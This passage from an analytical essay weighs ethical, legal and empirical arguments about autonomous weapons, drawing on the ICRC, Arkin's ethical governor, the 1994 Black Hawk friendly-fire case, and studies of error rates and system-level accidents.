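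The memorandum by Human Rights Watch and IHRC contains a partial remedy. If the law required meaningful human control, a commander would be liable for using a weapon without it, even if the weapon did nothing unlawful. An army could then name the responsible person before switching the weapon on. That person would need to know the weapon and the area well, but wouldn't need to approve each shot. The accountability argument therefore supports strict rules on activation more than it supports requiring a person to approve each shot.

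### The victim's dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a version of the dignity argument that no test result could refute. In a passage that Heller quotes, he calls a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and says it cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than people. He argues that a human being should decide afresh each time. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, whom Heller also quotes, object that a machine reduces its victim to a data point. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) calls it dehumanising to let systems harm people as a result of machine processing.

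The argument for a ban depends on four claims. The first is that killing in war, even when lawful, is acceptable only if the killer recognises the victim as a human being. The second is that a program that compares sensor readings with a profile is incapable of such recognition. The third is that the officer who activated the program cannot supply it either, because he never considered this particular victim. The fourth is that killing without this recognition is a wrong grave enough to outweigh the lives that a more accurate machine would save.

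Heller replies that the argument would condemn much of modern warfare. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't see the people it kills, and neither do gunners who return fire at a position shown on radar. In "signature strikes", drone crews have killed groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. If it is wrong to kill people one hasn't individually considered, all of these are wrong too. Sparrow holds that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves because they violate respect for the enemy's humanity, but he accepts that one might see the robot as a tool. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer and the people the officer intends to kill.

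A defender of the dignity argument can accept much of this and condemn signature strikes as well, since a practice isn't right just because armies have long followed it. The cases also differ, because a drone crew can look again at the men on the screen before firing. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon has, in the ICRC's example, directed it at armoured vehicles that match a technical signature, within a given number of square kilometres, during the next minutes or hours. But the torpedo works in much the same way, and it can kill a submarine's crew.

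Another version of the argument is that people suffer more when they fear death from a machine than from a soldier. Ozlem Ulgen supports this with data on drone killings in Yemen. Heller answers that these data can't show a special fear of autonomy, because the drones had human operators. People under bombardment can't tell whether a person or a program released the bomb. Heller supposes that most people want above all to survive, and that some who can't might prefer a quick death from an accurate machine to a slow one from a soldier who shoots badly. This is conjecture, but it seems right that victims would care more about being spared than about who decides. Still, it doesn't fully refute the argument, because people can be wronged without noticing.

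Some critics want killing to weigh on someone's conscience. Heller doubts that it weighs on many soldiers in a firefight, who mostly want to stay alive. He cites studies in which drone operators had much lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat, and adds that the person who programs or activates an autonomous weapon may feel a burden too.

### What the Red Cross asks for

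The ICRC's proposals are narrower than the principle that a person must decide on every target. In May 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* welcomed the recommendation as a very significant step.

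The ICRC's 2026 paper bases all three parts on the way these weapons work. Once a person activates one, events in its surroundings determine what it strikes and when. Activation is therefore the last point at which a person can be sure of judging whether an attack is lawful. That judgement has to cover every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area, while it is active.

Nobody can make this judgement when using an unpredictable weapon. The ICRC compares using one to "blind firing", and the law already prohibits weapons that an attacker can't direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC is especially worried about software that keeps learning after activation, and about swarms whose combined behaviour designers can describe only as probabilities.

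Weapons that target people raise a different problem, because an officer may understand the software perfectly and still not know whether the person it detects two hours later will be fighting, surrendering or unconscious. An army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, which could breach the ban on denying quarter. The ICRC points to landmines as a precedent. States restricted them in 1980 and 1996, found the restrictions inadequate, and in 1997 most states banned mines that a person sets off, though anti-vehicle mines remained lawful.

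The remaining weapons attack objects, and attacking some objects puts civilians at much less risk than attacking others. A profile based on the sound and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to fit a merchant ship, but a profile of the utility trucks that enemy soldiers use will also fit the trucks of fleeing families. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, for a limited time, in a limited area with no civilians present, and under a supervisor who can step in. It notes that armies already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way, mainly against missiles and other projectiles.

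Article 36 agrees that anti-missile systems such as Iron Dome and Aegis should remain legal. Their users can know what will trigger them and control where and for how long they run, and the targets are weapons. On the first night, the airfield battery was set to fire at missiles in closed airspace for one hour, which would probably pass both organisations' tests. It would fail the ICRC's test on the second night because airliners were flying nearby.

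These proposals fit the argument from context better than the argument from dignity. Because a tank is military by nature, the ICRC's rules could let a machine kill its crew but not the soldier standing beside it. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid mistakes, since a tank is much easier to tell from a civilian object than a fighter is from a civilian. But if the wrong lies in a machine killing a human being, the distinction is hard to justify, because there are people inside the tank. In its 2018 ethics report, the ICRC recognised this problem and said that ethical concerns might limit even weapons aimed at objects, depending on the risk to human life. The 2026 paper excludes ethical concerns from its scope.

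### If machines proved more accurate

If fair trials showed that machines attacked fewer wrong targets than human crews without missing more real threats, the argument from context would fail for the conditions tested, and might even support using machines. Heller infers from the rule on precautions that a state would have to use an autonomous weapon if it could reduce civilian deaths by doing so, and Heyns acknowledged in 2013 that such an obligation might arise.

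The ICRC says that the same rule may require an attacker to choose a weapon that allows human intervention, if this would reduce harm to civilians. If intervention would increase the harm, that reasoning would favour letting the machine operate without it. A commander would still have to judge whether conditions in the trials resembled those where the weapon was about to operate, because the ICRC insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, however well the machine performs.

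Those who appeal to dignity disagree about whether better technology could outweigh their objection. Sparrow accepts that if autonomous weapons killed fewer noncombatants, there would be a strong case for using them whatever the other ethical concerns. Daniele Amoroso and his co-authors hold that no technical improvement could override the dignity objection. On this view, if crews wrongly killed ten civilians in a thousand attacks and machines killed five, we should still use crews, even though five more people, who also have dignity, would die. Heller thinks no one can refute a person who accepts those deaths. The dignity argument is a more persuasive reason to keep people in charge when the two error rates are close.

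More accurate weapons might also be used more often. Cottier warns that states may go to war more readily if fewer of their own troops are at risk. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks the people who raise it understate it, because weapons that spare civilians also make war easier to start. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. If machines halved the rate of wrongful deaths per attack but states launched three times as many attacks, total wrongful deaths would rise by half.

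## The case that machines would make fewer errors

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin says he thinks armed robots could behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and that this would save enough civilians to make the robots worth building. Lawyers and officials who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons have made related arguments, though many of their examples concern improvements in bombs rather than in decisions.

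### Why a robot might do better than a soldier

Arkin, writing around 2010, first argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a man in a doorway has a gun may shoot first because he could be killed if he waits. A commander can have a robot wait or move closer, risking only the machine. The military analyst Larry Lewis recommends the same "tactical patience", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

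This is probably the strongest part of the argument, but it doesn't apply when the weapon is there to protect people. The battery at the airfield can't delay firing until a missile is confirmed as real, because a wrong guess would endanger everyone on the base. The advantage also comes from having no crew in danger, so it supports remotely controlled weapons, such as a drone flown from another continent, as much as autonomous ones.

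Arkin points out that designers can build robots without the fear, anger and frustration that cloud soldiers' judgement. But he says that abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones are well documented, even though human operators control them. The operators' distance from the fighting evidently didn't prevent the abuses.

A robot without anger would also lack reluctance to kill. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since doubted these figures. If many soldiers do hold back, robots would fire at more of the real targets, but they would also fire at some people whom a reluctant soldier would have spared.

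People under stress tend to distort new information to fit what they already believe, which psychologists call "scenario fulfilment". Arkin, following the political scientist Scott Sagan, thinks it contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, and says robots need not share this weakness. But they have a related one. ARI, an American policy group, warned in April 2026 that a targeting program trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another. Such a program may misclassify an unfamiliar object as a familiar one.

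Finally, Arkin expects robots to have better sensors, such as radar that works through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person could. Soldiers could also get data from better sensors on a display, but it is harder to give them a robot's speed, which matters most when there are only seconds to decide.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed software to keep such a robot within the law. This "ethical governor" takes its name from the device that James Watt used to regulate steam engines. The robot's control system proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal before the weapon can fire:

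1. The sensors label each object, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, and attach a degree of certainty. Below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire.
2. The software turns the sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital".
3. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
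4. If there is no violation, it checks whether the mission's rules require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if even this harm is too great for the target's military importance.

The researchers tested a prototype of the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone detected enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and its control system proposed an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die.

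The simulation showed that software can apply written rules to facts it already has. It didn't test whether a robot could establish those facts, since the designers assumed accurate identification would eventually be possible. If the sensors had mistaken civilians in an open field for enemy soldiers, the governor would have had no basis for blocking an attack.

The proportionality check also depends on earlier human judgements. The prototype scored each target's military importance from one to five and had a table of how much civilian harm each score permitted, for example a low level at two and a high level at five. The researchers invented these limits for the demonstration, along with the weapons' blast radii. A real army would have to decide how much harm to taxi passengers it would accept in order to attack a convoy, and the governor would then apply that limit consistently, whether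 or not it was a good one.

Arkin lists many reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, ethnic hatred and the belief that terror will help them win. A robot has none of these motives, but its commanders may. The governor's design lets operators override some rules but requires two-key permission to change those that encode the laws of war. An army that wanted to punish a village could presumably obtain both keys. Arkin hopes that robots would also monitor the soldiers around them and report violations, which might deter some crimes, though an unarmed robot with a camera could do the same.

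He acknowledged it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. The "daunting problems" he listed included translating the law into a form machines can use and telling combatants from civilians.

### What the soldier survey measured

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team in Iraq in August and September 2006. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

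| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that all noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |

About 10% of both groups said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant stealing from them, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). The acting Army surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreatment.

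Published figures from the survey differ. The 45% in Arkin's article implies that 55% of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share who would report at 44%, or 581 of 1,320. On either figure, many soldiers would not commit to reporting a serious crime.

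The survey supports Arkin's point about emotion, since soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants. But it provides very little evidence about launch errors, because the published questions cover misconduct, such as kicking a civilian, and don't count honest mistakes, such as shooting a civilian believed to be a fighter. The questions also don't cover how often soldiers fired, so nobody can calculate an error rate per shot from the answers.

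Soldiers' conduct can also improve without robots. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders held training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from films such as *Platoon* to discuss how to treat civilians. Before the training, 54 of 397 soldiers (13.6%) reported unnecessary damage to private property, compared with 21 of 421 (5.0%) about three months later. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%.

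The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had just been trained may have been less willing to admit misconduct. Still, if even half of the improvement was real, a short discussion achieved a good part of what Arkin wants from robots. A machine that behaves better than the soldiers of 2006 might not behave better than well-trained soldiers.

### The case against a ban

The law professors Anderson and Waxman (2013) make a more cautious case in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that a ban would avoid the risks of autonomous weapons but risk losing whatever protection automation could offer civilians. They would instead let codes of conduct develop gradually from the existing laws of war. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they concede that nobody knows how large the benefits would be, but say it would be "morally wrong not to seek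 such gains".

CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) makes a similar objection to bans based on the limits of current technology: "What if technology improves?" This is a fair question, particularly because treaties are hard to amend. But armies also find it hard to give up weapons. ARI notes that weapons programmes acquire political supporters and that forces come to depend on their equipment, so postponing regulation also has lasting effects.

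The argument is strongest against a ban on research and weaker against the Red Cross's narrower proposals, which would let states study autonomous weapons and use them against missiles. Anyone who wanted to build a weapon that targets people would still need some reason to expect it to do better than humans at that task.

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, offers more concrete examples. It describes five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

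- Munitions can destroy or disable themselves, so that they don't kill someone later.
- Software can search hours of drone video and alert commanders to civilians.
- Better models can predict how much damage an attack will do.
- Automated guidance can hit the intended target more accurately.
- Robots and defensive systems can give soldiers more time before they have to shoot back.

The paper's best-known example of accuracy is the bombing of the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper also mentions a missile under development with a ten-pound warhead, designed to strike within a metre of its target. An attacker with accurate weapons can fire fewer of them and use smaller warheads, both of which reduce the danger to people nearby.

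Some of the examples involve no decision to attack. A sensor called Boomerang uses microphones to locate the source of gunfire in less than a second, so soldiers are less likely to shoot at the wrong building. That seems a real benefit, but people can have it and still make the launch decision themselves. The paper concludes that states should encourage innovation and not "stigmatize or ban" these technologies, although much of its evidence concerns technologies that would still be allowed under a ban on weapons that choose their own human targets.

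American officials have made broader claims about AI in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and suggests targets and ways to attack them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, as saying that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called it "revolutionary" that commanders could go from identifying a target to attacking it within one system. Both men were describing tools that support human decisions, and neither quoted remark includes an error rate.

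ARI wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, but it goes further in one respect, calling Maven the clearest available example of automated target recognition that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors. It gives no measurement for this, and the study it cites for Maven's speed dates from 2016, a year before the project began. ARI's stronger argument for autonomy is that an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, so that the weapon must either act alone or stop working. This may be a good military reason for autonomy, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons would make fewer errors, and ARI itself points out that nobody could intervene if the weapon made a mistake.

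### Aiming, identifying and judging

Arguments that machines would make fewer errors often merge three claims: that machines aim better, identify targets better, and are better at judging whether an attack is lawful. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others, since a precise weapon can still be aimed at the wrong person.

The claim about aiming has good support, including Thanh Hoa and the self-correcting naval gunsight of the Second World War. But a person normally chooses a laser-guided bomb's target, so the bomb's accuracy supports automating guidance without settling who should make the launch decision.

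Support for the claim about identification depends on the task. Machines are very good at measuring speed, direction and the origin of a sound, and they can search more video than any team of analysts. Identifying a person's role in a war, or noticing that a building has changed its use, is harder for them. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people. According to a preliminary military assessment reported by Klare, the intelligence maps did not show that part of a former base had become a school. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played a role. More computing power may not be enough to prevent such errors, because a machine using the same outdated data could easily have made the same mistake.

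The claim that machines judge lawfulness better has the least support. The governor's tests used invented values, and the simulation supplied the facts. The American working paper describes helping commanders assess civilian harm, which leaves the judgement with them.

More plausibly, people could make the legal judgement in advance and have the machine apply it. Lawyers and officers could write the rules calmly, over months, and a weapon would follow them when a frightened soldier might not. The guest post on the ICRC blog mentioned earlier supports something like this, saying that attackers may sometimes meet their legal duties by relying on an autonomous weapon. This could well prevent errors where the rules are clear, such as a ban on firing into a marked zone around a hospital. It is much less useful for proportionality, where the right answer depends on facts that the lawyers and officers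 couldn't foresee.

### Tomorrow's machine and today's soldier

Arkin compares real soldiers, whose failings are on record, with robots that he expects to exist eventually, "despite the current state of the art". This favours the robots because he can imagine them without faults. Heller accuses critics of autonomous weapons of the opposite mistake, comparing real machines with ideal soldiers.

A fairer comparison would give soldiers and robots the same amount of time to improve. Future soldiers would have better training, could use a robot to look around a corner, and would see the same sensor output. Much of the robot's advantage might then disappear, apart from its speed and lack of emotion. Future enemies would have improved as well. ARI expects opponents to corrupt training data and disguise objects in ways that fool software. A test without such deception would miss the errors it causes.

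Arkin could still be right about the long run. Software has improved enormously since he wrote, and objections based on the robots of 2010 now carry very little weight. But a commander has to choose between the weapons and crews available today, and can't settle that choice with a forecast about later machines.

### Error rates and total errors

Even if machines do have a lower error rate, they may make more errors altogether. The total is the error rate multiplied by the number of launches:

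- Crews that launch 100 attacks and err in 2% of them make 2 errors.
- Machines that launch 1,000 attacks and err in 1% of them make 10 errors.

The machines have half the crews' error rate but carry out ten times as many launches, so they make five times as many errors. They would have to reduce their error rate to 0.2% to match the crews' total.

The error rate per attack and the total number of errors are useful for different decisions. If an attack will happen anyway, the error rate indicates whether a crew or a machine should carry it out. A government deciding whether to buy the machines should also consider how many attacks it will launch once it has them, because that number affects the total, which people who live near the targets have the most reason to care about.

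The number of launches could realistically increase. By the White House's count, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Klare says that Maven can review the damage after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes, and ARI cites reports that automated targeting sustained a pace that people alone could not. If 1% of 13,000 targets were wrong, there would be 130 errors, and at 0.1% there would still be 13. These percentages are illustrative, and Klare gives no measured rate.

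Supporters of automation can reply that precise attacks replace cruder ones. Guided bombs made further large raids on the Thanh Hoa bridge unnecessary after seven years of attacks, so accuracy can reduce the number of launches. It can also reduce the harm from each error. If the crews' 2 errors each killed 30 people with large bombs, and the machines' 10 errors each killed 3 with small warheads, the crews would kill 60 people by mistake and the machines 30. This reply is strong where small guided weapons replace large unguided ones, but weaker where armies already have guided weapons and automation mainly supplies more targets for them.

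Faster attacks might also shorten a war. Suppose crews launch 100 attacks a month with a 2% error rate, making 2 errors a month, while machines launch 1,000 attacks in one month, make 10 errors and end the war. If each error is equally deadly, the machines do less harm than the crews would in any war longer than five months.

This argument depends on whether the extra attacks end the war sooner. The 2018 American paper makes humanitarian claims, but it doesn't say that the extra attacks would do this. An enemy may refuse to surrender, or may acquire similar machines and attack faster too. It is also very hard to check afterwards whether the attacks shortened the war, because nobody can observe how long it would have lasted with slower attacks. If the war lasts five months despite the faster attacks, the machines make 50 errors in that time, whereas the crews would have made 10.

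## The case that errors belong to people and machines together

Arkin's robot and Heller's exhausted recruit each act alone, but launch decisions rarely involve only one person or one machine. At the airfield, the software could apply its rules correctly to outdated route data, the operator could follow her training exactly, and the battery could still shoot down an airliner. On the third view, "human error" and "machine error" are poor categories because most wrong shots come from the way operators, software, training and procedures affect one another.

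### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The idea comes from research on industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways, so a fault in one part can disrupt another that nobody thought was connected to it. They are also tightly coupled, with so little slack between steps that a fault spreads before anyone understands what is happening.

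*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck relief valve.

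A system can have one of Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, without the other. Staff who draw up a target list over several days may work in a complex organisation, but they have time to notice a mistake. A landmine leaves no time to correct one, but it is so simple that anyone can predict what will set it off. An air-defence battery in automatic mode during a raid is both complex and tightly coupled. Scharre considers the shootdowns of two allied aircraft by Patriot batteries in 2003 to be normal accidents.

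The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that safety measures could create new dangers. During the Cold War, for example, a bomber circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could tell them whether the cause was an attack or a broken link. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar station, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

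A rival group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. They credited backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation and people learn from small mistakes. Sagan replied that armed forces have goals besides safety, and that secrecy and fear of blame make it hard for them to learn.

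Both theories are difficult to refute. An accident can seem to confirm Perrow's theory, as a long period without one can the other, but an accident that is inevitable "eventually" could happen next year or in a thousand years. Scharre acknowledges that designers often can't predict the accident rate. The theories are more useful for deciding what to examine, such as how much time a crew has to recover from a fault and whether people report near misses.

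### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, both pilots saw the helicopters before firing, and no computer chose the target. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected the Kurds from Iraqi aircraft. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft were directing air traffic.

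- **09:21.** The Black Hawks enter the zone and report to the AWACS. They stay on the radio frequency for aircraft en route and transmit an IFF code that is wrong for the zone. The controllers correct neither.
- **10:12.** After a stop, the helicopters fly into mountains and vanish from the radar. An officer on the AWACS sends an alert to the senior director's screen. He does nothing, and it disappears after a minute.
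- **10:20.** The F-15s enter the zone on a different frequency. Their orders mention Black Hawks but give no times or routes.
- **10:21.** A controller believes the helicopters have landed and removes their "friendly" symbols from the screens.
- **10:22.** The lead pilot reports a radar contact, and the controller replies that he sees nothing there. One IFF query gets no answer. Another gets a friendly reply for a moment, then nothing.
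- **10:25.** The pilot reports the contact again. The helicopters' IFF signals are now visible on the AWACS, but nobody tells him that they may be friendly.
- **10:28.** He flies past at about 450 knots and identifies the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq used. His wingman also passes and says he sees two. He later testified that he had not meant to confirm the type.
- **10:30.** The lead pilot destroys one helicopter, and the wingman destroys the other about half a minute later.

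According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, the pilots flew past the helicopters at speeds, heights and distances that made them unlikely to see the markings. The Black Hawks also had fuel tanks on small side wings, where a Hind carries weapons, and nobody had told the pilots to expect this.

The Air Force's investigation board blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and a failure to integrate the Army's helicopters with Air Force operations. The AWACS crew then made mistakes, and so did the two pilots.

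Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, explained in *Friendly Fire* (2000) how such a chain can form without anyone being especially reckless, through a process he called "practical drift". People adapt written rules to their daily work, and the adaptations become normal after months without trouble. But each unit assumes that the others still follow the written rules. The helicopter crews kept their usual frequency and code inside the zone. The AWACS crew didn't think that controlling Army helicopters was their job. The fighter pilots expected to be the first aircraft in the zone that day, although the Black Hawks had entered an hour earlier.

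Small departures can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. If four safeguards must all fail before a friendly aircraft is lost, and each fails independently one time in ten, all four fail together once in 10,000 flights. If drift raises each failure rate to three in ten, the combined rate rises 81-fold, to about one in 123. The real safeguards weren't independent, since the missing flight times and the AWACS crew's inattention both reflected the poor integration of the helicopters.

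But an account based on drift can understate individual responsibility. GAO pointed out that the pilots were required to report unidentified aircraft to a particular officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop the encounter. The board's report left out this requirement and cited incorrect testimony that the officer lacked that authority. About a week before the shootdown, the director of operations had repeated the reporting rule because F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an encounter with an Iraqi aircraft. The organisation had therefore responded to a warning sign, as high-reliability theorists recommend, but the pilots still didn't contact the officer. Officials also told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency.

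The military investigated 14 officers. One was tried by court-martial and acquitted, ten received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. The Pentagon and the Air Force also made hundreds of changes, including adding the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily orders.

It is hard to say whether a machine would have done better, because the result would have depended on which rule a person had written. A program that held fire after any friendly IFF reply would have spared the helicopters, but one that required a steady reply might have attacked them.

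### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre accepts that people make mistakes, and even that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a weapon under human control. He worries about how much damage an autonomous weapon can do if it starts attacking the wrong targets, before anyone can stop it. This "damage potential" depends on the warhead, the number of shots the weapon carries, how far and how fast it operates, and how long people need to notice the problem and intervene.

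He compares four weapons that attack radars. Two exist, and the other two are hypothetical drones. All four could use the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | How long it can search | Wrong targets before people can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes at most | One per launch |
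| Harpy, a munition that circles and searches | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy already in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person, each time | Many hours, but each missile only briefly | One per approval |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A laboratory test of the seeker would give the same error rate for all four weapons, although their mistakes could have very different consequences.

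Human approval may not prevent the first wrong shot, as Scharre acknowledges, but it lets people withhold the next one. This only works if they learn quickly that the first shot was wrong. Over Iraq, the wingman fired at the second Black Hawk within half a minute, while both pilots still believed they were attacking Iraqis. News of the mistake came later, from Kurdish civilians. Approving each shot is most useful when people can see the results and have some time between shots.

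Identical autonomous weapons add another danger, because a flaw in one is probably present in all of them. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had missed. An enemy who finds a way to deceive one autonomous weapon could use the same method against the rest.

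Suppose 1,000 crews each have a 1% chance of attacking a friendly unit during a war, and their mistakes are independent. We should expect about ten such attacks, and nearly always between two and 20. Now suppose 1,000 identical drones share a fault that conditions in the war have a 1% chance of triggering. The average is still ten, but 99 wars out of 100 would have no attacks on friendly units and the other would have 1,000. An army might survive ten mistakes but lose the war because of 1,000, so the average error rate isn't enough to choose between crews and drones.

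The contrast is less extreme in practice, because crews share training and habits. After a Patriot crew shot down a British aircraft in 2003, Army investigators criticised the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Engineers can also correct every copy of identical software at once, though only after someone finds the fault, whereas retraining 1,000 crews takes much longer. Scharre's advice to consider the combined damage that all the copies in use at one time could do seems sound, and it gives armies a reason to introduce such weapons in small numbers.

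### Linked errors

Heller argued that autonomous weapons would misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do. In her reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) objects to comparing the two. She observes that armies mostly combine AI with people, and argues that we should therefore study how the combinations work instead of asking which component is better.

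Bo says that human and machine errors are often linked. One of her examples is targeting software that counts regular changes of phone number, together with other signs, as evidence that someone is a fighter. Suppose such software selects a shopkeeper who keeps losing his phone, and an officer takes a short look and approves a strike that kills him. A source told +972 Magazine that staff using Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. It would be arbitrary to call the shopkeeper's death either a human error or a machine error, because somebody chose phone number changes as a sign, the software applied it, and the officer approved the strike.

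She also uses the idea of a "forced error", in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. People tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. In aviation, they kept holding pilots responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo wants criminal law to take account of programmers and others who shape an attack, and she worries that calling civilian deaths "mistakes" can conceal failures of the whole system.

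Bo doubts that accuracy figures can settle the matter, because a rate from one sample may not hold in a new war, states haven't agreed on an acceptable rate, and there are few statistics on human errors for comparison. These are good reasons to distrust a percentage for software tested by itself, but not to give up on comparison. Bo herself compares two designs when she says that the potential for error is even greater with fast, large-scale decision-support systems than with autonomous weapons. She may be right, but her claim needs the kind of evidence that she finds missing.

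### Fewer decisions in the heat of the moment

If errors build up over a whole process, the moment before firing may be a poor time to prevent them. The analyst Larry Lewis argues this in a 2018 paper for CNA, an American research organisation that studies military operations. Ekelhof had described how control is spread over the targeting process, and Lewis adds evidence from Afghanistan that exercising control earlier in that process saves lives.

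Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, although people made the decisions to fire. New rules in 2005, 2007 and 2008 failed to prevent further serious incidents. After at least 26 civilians died at Bala Balouk in May 2009, the coalition's new commander, Stanley McChrystal, changed how units prepared. Planners considered the risks to civilians and looked for alternatives, such as placing snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery or bombing. Units also watched areas for longer to learn what normal life looked like and be less likely to mistake it for a threat.

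Civilian casualties caused by coalition forces fell over time, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness or increase in the coalition's own casualties. Lewis attributes this to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing earlier years with later ones, and troop numbers and the fighting also changed over that time. No similar group of units kept the old procedures for comparison.

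Early preparation also has limits. In February 2010 US helicopters attacked a civilian convoy in Uruzgan, causing 23 casualties, after a drone had watched it for about three and a half hours. Image analysts had reported children, but the report never reached the troops on the ground deciding whether to attack. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women were in the convoy. The failure occurred well before the first shot, but a human check at the end still prevented further harm.

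### Comparing whole systems

We can tell which of two designs makes fewer errors even if nobody can say whether the operator or the software made them. An investigator can compare one complete arrangement of software, displays, crew, training and orders with another by counting the false and missed engagements of each.

CNA reports that in Afghanistan, the rate of civilian-casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft. Many people had expected drones to harm fewer civilians, as their excellent cameras and precise weapons would suggest. Lewis attributes the higher rate to a complicated chain of command, poor sharing of information, and procedures that had become lax because people trusted the technology. The figure applies to one period of one war, and the missions may have differed.

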